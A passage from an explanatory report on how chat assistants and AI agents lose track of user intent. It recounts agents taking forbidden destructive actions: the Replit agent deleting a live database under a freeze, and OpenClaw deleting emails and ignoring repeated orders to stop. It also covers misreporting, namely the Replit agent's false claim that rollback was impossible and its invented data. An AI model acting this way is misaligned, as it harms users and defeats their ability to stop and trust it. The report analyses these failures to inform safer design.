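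Real conversations differ from these in ways that could make models do better or worse. Few people split a request into five pieces, though GPT-4o did worse even when there were only two. Real users also change their minds, which Laban and colleagues expect would make models do worse still. But a real user may notice a wrong answer and say so. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) points out that an experiment with a fixed, simulated user can't show what people do once a model starts to go wrong.

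### Have newer models improved?

Chat assistants have improved somewhat. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a February 2026 news report, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that accuracy dropped by 33 percent instead of 39. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on programming tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on five models in September. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest with full requests but did not have the smallest loss, so being better at the task does not necessarily make a model better at handling the conversation.

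Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies mislead it. They replayed finished conversations but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, far less than the models had lost. They rose by 22 points for commands to other software but fell by 13 for code, probably because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers and made 15 percent of the right ones wrong. Early guesses therefore do harm in many conversations, but deleting all the model's earlier replies is too crude a remedy.

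Other tests from 2026 show similar declines, but the cause is less certain. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75 on the opening question and 59 on the next, though later questions may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on the second follow-up, but the paper notes that its scoring method could account for some of the difference. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models lost accuracy over several turns even when they could search documents, partly because a question split across turns makes a poorer search query.

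### Why training may favour an answer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it on preferences. A person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. The rater sees only the replies, not the conversation that would follow each one. Someone comparing a complete reference for Sam with the question "Is this for a job or for renting a home?" may well prefer the reference, even though asking the question would have led to a better reference.

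In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues found some evidence for this. In one widely used collection of preferences, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. They then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during training. Training on example conversations made no clear difference. But the longer they trained it on preferences, the less its grounding acts matched where people had used them.

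The evidence is less clear on whether this training makes models ask fewer questions. After preference training, Mistral asked fewer follow-ups but acknowledged more, and its rate of clarifications stayed below 1 percent. Preferences can't be the whole cause, because models have some tendency to carry out instructions even before developers train them to, probably because the text they learn from contains so many instructions followed by answers. When ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, gave Laban and colleagues' paper an award, it pointed to a wider "dissonant gap" between most training data and how people use the models.

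### Training models to wait, and the price of a question

If rewarding single replies is the problem, developers can reward the result of a whole conversation instead. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports one attempt. The model practised on simulated conversations in which requests arrived in pieces, with more pieces as it improved. It was rewarded for correct answers and for declining to answer when it did not yet have enough information. Its score on Laban and colleagues' test rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent, and the rate at which it correctly declined to answer rose from 33.5 to 73.4 percent.

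Holding back is enough in that test because the simulated user always provides another piece. But the landlord thinks the request is already complete, so an assistant that only waited would get nothing more from him. It would have to work out what was missing and ask for it.

Telling a model to ask is easier but less precise. In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use all three grounding acts in the emotional support conversations. Follow-ups rose from 11 to 42 percent of its messages, well above the human supporters' 28 percent, and often came where a person would not have asked. The 2025 study used a program to pick out requests that needed a question, and added the instruction only to those. With this method, a small Llama model scored 54 percent on Rifts, more than twice the score of any of the others. But a very similar program had chosen the benchmark's requests, so the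 method may work less well on other requests.

Needless questions waste the user's time. In the example of the reference, the assistant's question and the landlord's answer add 14 words, while a wrong guess adds 161, counting the unwanted draft and the correction. If every word counts equally, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 9 percent. But if the landlord stops reading the wrong draft after 20 words, a wrong guess adds only 31 words, and asking is worthwhile only if the chance is above 45 percent.

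Assistants write quickly and people skim, so guessing what the user means is often sensible when the user will see a mistake at once. Asking is more useful when a mistake would be hard to notice or undo. Questions may also lead people to reveal private information, as Shaikh and colleagues note, and word counts don't measure that risk.

### Whether people correct a machine

An assistant that guesses depends on its user to correct it. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, found that people make less effort to do this when they think they are dealing with a machine. All the participants talked with a chatbot, but some read its replies on a screen while others heard a person speak them aloud, and only some knew that a chatbot was producing the words. Participants were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding if they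 read the replies on a screen or knew that a chatbot had produced them.

This may be consistent with the chat logs, even though users there repaired far more often with an AI than with a person. Corti and Gillespie's participants all had the same chatbot as a partner, so the experiment compared how people respond to similar misunderstandings. Users of chat assistants may repair more because they meet more misunderstandings, and still not question errors that they would have questioned with a person.

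### Showing what the assistant is unsure of

If an assistant displayed its doubts, users would know which answers to check. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this in September in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They used recordings from their earlier puzzle task, in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 placed it. The model had chosen the right piece only 36 percent of the time in these recordings. The 210 participants each read part of a conversation, judged whether the model had understood, and said whether they would accept its choice.

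| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt added to about half the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt added when the model had reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

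With the original message alone, participants could not tell right choices from wrong ones. The message often repeated the person's own vague words, which sounded like agreement. When the researchers, who knew the answers, added an expression of doubt to the message only for wrong choices, people could tell right from wrong about as well as those who could see the board.

In real use, an assistant's wrong choices aren't identified in advance. When the warnings were based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones. People accepted those 13 right choices 49 percent of the time, down from 87 percent. Their acceptance of wrong choices without a warning rose from 56 to 62 percent, which may be chance but is what one would expect if people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the choice was right. The test was also hard for the model,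 because on these recordings its estimates were no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones. On the full set of recordings they were somewhat better.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all reported more uncertainty when an instruction was vague. But when the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the right one, the reported uncertainty hardly changed, even though errors rose from 19 to 50 percent. The models often chose a lookalike with nearly the same confidence, and as in the fundamental common ground breakdown, a partner that wrongly believes it has understood has no reason to ask for clarification.

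Even when the models reported uncertainty, they seldom asked for clarification. When the puzzle was shown as a picture, GPT-4.1 asked after 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7 percent and GPT-5.5 after 6.2 percent. GPT-5 did ask more often on turns where the original player had gone wrong, at 22 percent compared with 11 percent on other turns.

The participants only judged recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how a live conversation would have continued. Still, the plain description looks like the most practical of these aids. It made people accept about a quarter fewer wrong choices without making them reject right ones, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. An assistant could do the same for the landlord by beginning its draft with "Here is a reference from Sam's employer." Those seven words would let the landlord correct the guess before reading further.

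## AI agents on long tasks: lost instructions and unreported trouble

The landlord could correct the chat assistant because he read its draft before using it. An AI agent on a long task may take hundreds of actions between messages from its user. Meanwhile, the user relies on the agent to keep to its original instructions and to report anything that goes wrong. In two widely reported incidents, agents deleted things their users had told them to leave alone.

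### A database under a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent about nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from requests in plain English. Lemkin had founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and the app was for its members. He declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without permission, but the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

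Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that the agent had deleted data from the live app and wrote that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

The agent's own statements are less reliable. It told Lemkin he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, and it worked. Replit's introductory guide, quoted by The Stack, said a rollback covers changes to the database. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. SaaStr describes the false claim as part of an attempt to conceal what happened, but the agent could also have made it out of ignorance.

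The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It gave this explanation afterward, in reply to an angry user. Lemkin could test its false claim about the rollback, but nobody can test its claim about panic in the same way.

The agent probably hadn't lost the instruction, because Lemkin kept repeating it. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, although The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) seems to connect them with the agent's habit of inventing data instead. Two days after the deletion became public, Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately. Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze, which existed only in the conversation.

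Lemkin also wrongly assumed that the version of the app he was testing had a separate database from the live one. Replit used a single database for both. Like Dave with the handouts, Lemkin didn't know there was anything to ask about.

### "Don't action until I tell you to"

In February 2026, Summer Yue gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a Mac mini at her home, access to her main email inbox. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she said she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

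In the real inbox, the agent began deleting emails. A screenshot of the chat shows a command to throw away everything from before February 15 that was not on a list of ones to keep. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

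Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while the agent itself mentioned hundreds of emails, some of which it had only archived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. All these accounts are based on Yue's posts and screenshots, and no company has confirmed the details, as Replit did in its case.

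Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when its software shortened a long history.

### How a rule can vanish while the task survives

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An agent's window includes the conversation and everything the agent has read, such as emails, web pages and the results of its commands. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces older material with a summary so that work can continue. Developers call this compaction.

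Suppose, with invented numbers, that a context window holds 150,000 words and an average email has 300. A test inbox of 100 emails takes up 30,000 words, so the agent never needs to compact its context into a summary. An inbox of 5,000 emails contains 1.5 million words and would fill the window about ten times. Weeks of success with the small inbox would show that the agent could follow the rule, but not that it would still follow the rule after compaction.

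The next table shows how a summary might change such a job after the agent has read its first few hundred emails.

| | Before the summary | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Go through my inbox and suggest what to delete." | The user wants old emails cleared out. |
| Rule | "Don't delete anything until I say so." | |
| Progress | The full text of 450 emails, with notes on each | 450 emails read, of which 300 are old newsletters and receipts that can go |
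| Next step | Show the user the list | Delete these and continue |

The summary is short and mostly accurate. It keeps the task because every step so far has been part of it. The rule is easier to lose because the user stated it once, and obeying a prohibition leaves no record in the history. The summary also changes "suggest what to delete" to "cleared out", which removes the other hint that the user wanted to decide.

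After the summary, the agent has no sign that anything is missing and so no reason to ask. The user still believes the rule is in force, just as the pilots believed the altitude limits still applied after a runway change had erased them. Repeated summaries make losing the rule more likely. If each summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping the rule, the rule would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten summaries.

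It is less certain that this happened to Yue's instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". The reply seems to contradict her explanation, but her question restated the rule, so the agent could have answered this way even if it no longer had the rule when it was deleting emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another post in which Yue says she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one.

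Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop. Readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* said that OpenClaw has a built-in command for this, the single word "stop". If so, Yue's longer messages, which a person would have understood, may have reached the model as ordinary conversation without triggering the command.

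### What the user said and what the two agreed

Agents that work for one person over months also store notes outside the context window and look up those that seem relevant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agreements survive this process. They distinguish knowing about a user from knowing what the user and the agent have agreed. A user may dislike sales pitches, for example, without having authorized the agent to turn them down.

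In one scenario, an assistant accepts an invitation for its user and announces that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the calendar is free. In the first version, the user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In the second, the user ignores the announcement and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept in the first version and ask the user in the second.

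The researchers wrote 160 scenarios, each with five versions. In four of them, the assistant made a proposal, which the user accepted, ignored, accepted and later changed, or accepted only for certain cases. In the fifth, the assistant never made the proposal. The researchers embedded these exchanges in simulated histories of 18 sessions over two to five months. Four small, inexpensive models then acted on the later requests, with different kinds of access to the history.

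For the first two measures below, an agent had to act correctly in both halves of a matched pair. An agent that always acted or always asked would score zero, and one that chose by coin toss would score 25 percent. The columns for these measures show ranges across the models, and the last column shows the average of the four models.

| What the agent could consult | Told accepted proposals from ignored ones | Kept to the limits of an agreement | Followed a changed agreement |
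|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0–10% | 2–10% | Not reported |
| The entire history | 3–14% | 5–43% | 74% |
| One of four memory systems | 0–23% | 0–38% | 40–59% |

The last column is the most relevant to lost instructions. Agents that could read the whole history followed the user's latest instruction about three-quarters of the time, and those that relied on stored notes did so 15 to 34 percentage points less often.

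However, keeping the whole history did little to help agents recognize what the user had accepted. Agents with the whole history had the evidence they needed in 71 percent of the cases where they made mistakes. In reply to a proposal to turn on video for future calls, one user said, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." All four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, without asking.

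Memory systems can also record instructions that the user never gave. In another scenario, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. One memory system then recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models followed this supposed preference. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded between 86 and 100 percent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

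This reverses the roles in the fundamental common ground breakdown, where Gary took Dave's silence as confirmation. Here, a person's silence counts as consent in the machine's records.

Silence does sometimes mean consent, though. In real chats from the WildChat collection, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41 percent of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24 percent at all. The agents did badly even though the scenarios were clearer than many real conversations. Two human judges agreed with the researchers about the right action 88 percent of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether an agent could act without confirmation if it disclosed what it had assumed.

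Stronger models may do better, but reasoning helped one model, DeepSeek-Flash, only slightly unless its records showed which proposals the user had accepted. The model was scored on how well it told accepted proposals from ignored ones. When it received only the text of earlier proposals, turning on its reasoning raised its score from 4 to 7 percent. When each proposal was also labeled as accepted or not, reasoning raised the score from 43 to 73 percent.

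### Trouble the agent does not mention

An agent may remember all its instructions and still mislead its user, either by not mentioning an obstacle or by covering it up with false information. According to The Register, Lemkin complained before he discovered the deletion that the Replit agent had spent the day covering up bugs with invented data and false reports.

Suppose a user asks an agent for average monthly sales over a year, and the December file is missing. If the agent averages the other eleven months and reports only the result, the user gets a plausible number and no reason to doubt it. The agent has dropped part of the task without telling the user, which the Basic Compact forbids.

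A standing instruction to list whatever blocked the work would take the user little effort. But it could help only if the agent had noticed the missing file but hadn't thought it worth mentioning.

Agents often stop to consult people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of the agent's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

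The table lists common reasons for both kinds of stop. A language model sorted the reasons, and each list leaves out less common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
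| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code reported at least some of the trouble it met, such as missing access. But the number of questions an agent asked doesn't show how many it should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. In nearly a third of the interruptions, people supplied context or corrections, so they were still doing a good deal of the repair.

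New users interrupted about 5 percent of the agent's turns, and experienced users about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking every action to watching and stepping in. That works if the user is watching and can stop the agent, but Yue was on her phone and her agent kept going.

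### Approving every step, or approving a plan

Users can require an agent to ask before each action, but they soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. Most are probably harmless, so to test the exceptions, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

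The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than Lemkin, but the decline during a session resembles what happens to pilots who get frequent false alarms. An agent that asks about everything uses up the user's attention before the important question arrives.

Anthropic now uses an automatic check instead, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic was promoting the product it tested, but it is hard to attribute a 75-point gap to that. The check may be less useful for a rule like Yue's. Deleting an old newsletter is not dangerous, and was wrong only because she had asked the agent to wait. A checker given the same shortened history as the agent would have no record of her request.

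People examine written plans more carefully than individual requests. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of the requests. Reading one plan also takes less time than answering dozens of questions, and seeing all the steps together makes it easier to notice that a job is going in the wrong direction. Replit responded to Lemkin's case with a planning mode where users can discuss changes but the agent cannot make any.

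Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may not follow it. The agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their declared plans. A user who has approved a list of 300 newsletters for deletion needs the software to limit the agent to that list, or at least needs a message before the agent goes beyond it.

### Keeping a rule where the agent will find it

The simplest way to protect an instruction is to repeat it. In the chat experiments, restating the whole request at the end recovered part of the performance that models had lost. But users have to remember to do this, and Lemkin's repeated warnings did not stop his agent. Software could repeat the instruction for them. Inserting a 15-word rule before each of 1,000 actions would add 15,000 words, a tenth of the window in the earlier example. If the software replaced the old copy each time, the rule would add only 15 words.

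Another option is to store the rule in a file that the software reloads after every summary. Yue's agent added her rule to such a file after the incident, and Tom's Hardware explains that the file's contents effectively survive compaction. The user then has to maintain the file, because an old instruction to be proactive would survive along with a new one to wait.

The best evidence for written records comes from Chen and colleagues, who added a ledger of agreements to existing agents. The ledger recorded who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it, where it applied, and the words that showed this. Software checked the ledger before the agent took any consequential action. With the entire history available, DeepSeek-Flash's score for telling accepted proposals from ignored ones rose from 6 to 56 percent, and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 13 to 49 percent. With one of the memory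 systems, the rate of unauthorized actions fell from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek-Flash and from 44 to 8 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash.

Unlike the ledger that helped models keep promises in Wei and colleagues' experiment, this one also records what the user never agreed to. Agents using it still failed about half the pairs, so it did not make them reliable. These figures also don't measure how often a user would have to answer an extra question.

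### Limits that do not depend on memory

Lemkin and Yue both relied on an agent to obey a rule that it had the power to break. Replit's main correction after the incident was to separate the test database from the live one and confine the agent to the test version by default. An email account that let an agent read and label messages but not delete them would have protected Yue's inbox whether or not the agent kept her instruction. Such limits take effort to set up and cover only the actions that somebody thought to forbid, and someone has to lift them when the agent's work requires one of those actions.

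Checkpoints, which are saved copies of an earlier state, help when a limit was missing or wrong. Replit's rollback recovered Lemkin's data even though its agent had denied that this was possible. According to the guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards all later changes, including the user's own, so good work is lost too. It also can't recall an email the agent has sent. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but a long task has many actions, and a user needs to know which ones can't be undone before the agent takes them.

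### Notes for whoever continues the work

A compaction summary is a kind of handoff, in which the model writes a summary for itself and then continues without the original context. The shuttle controllers in Houston also wrote summaries before they left, but the incoming controllers could ask them questions, while an agent that has only the summary has nobody to ask.

Some products now give agents more access to earlier context. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an experimental feature that lets it keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. This requires little effort from the user, and people can also read a progress file of this kind to see what the agent has finished and what remains. There is still little evidence that such notes preserve a user's rules.

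Search in particular may not help, because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks. Chen and colleagues found a version of this problem in a memory system called A-Mem. Its stored notes recorded whether the user had accepted a proposal in 94 percent of the matched pairs, but the notes it retrieved for the later task never did. A search for notes about an invitation misses a reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" because the reply doesn't mention invitations.

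These notes could be improved by following the I-PASS method used in hospitals, which gives every handoff the same five parts whether or not the doctor thinks each one matters. An agent's summary could have a required entry for what the user has forbidden, copied word for word. An empty entry would give the agent a reason to ask the user before deleting anything.
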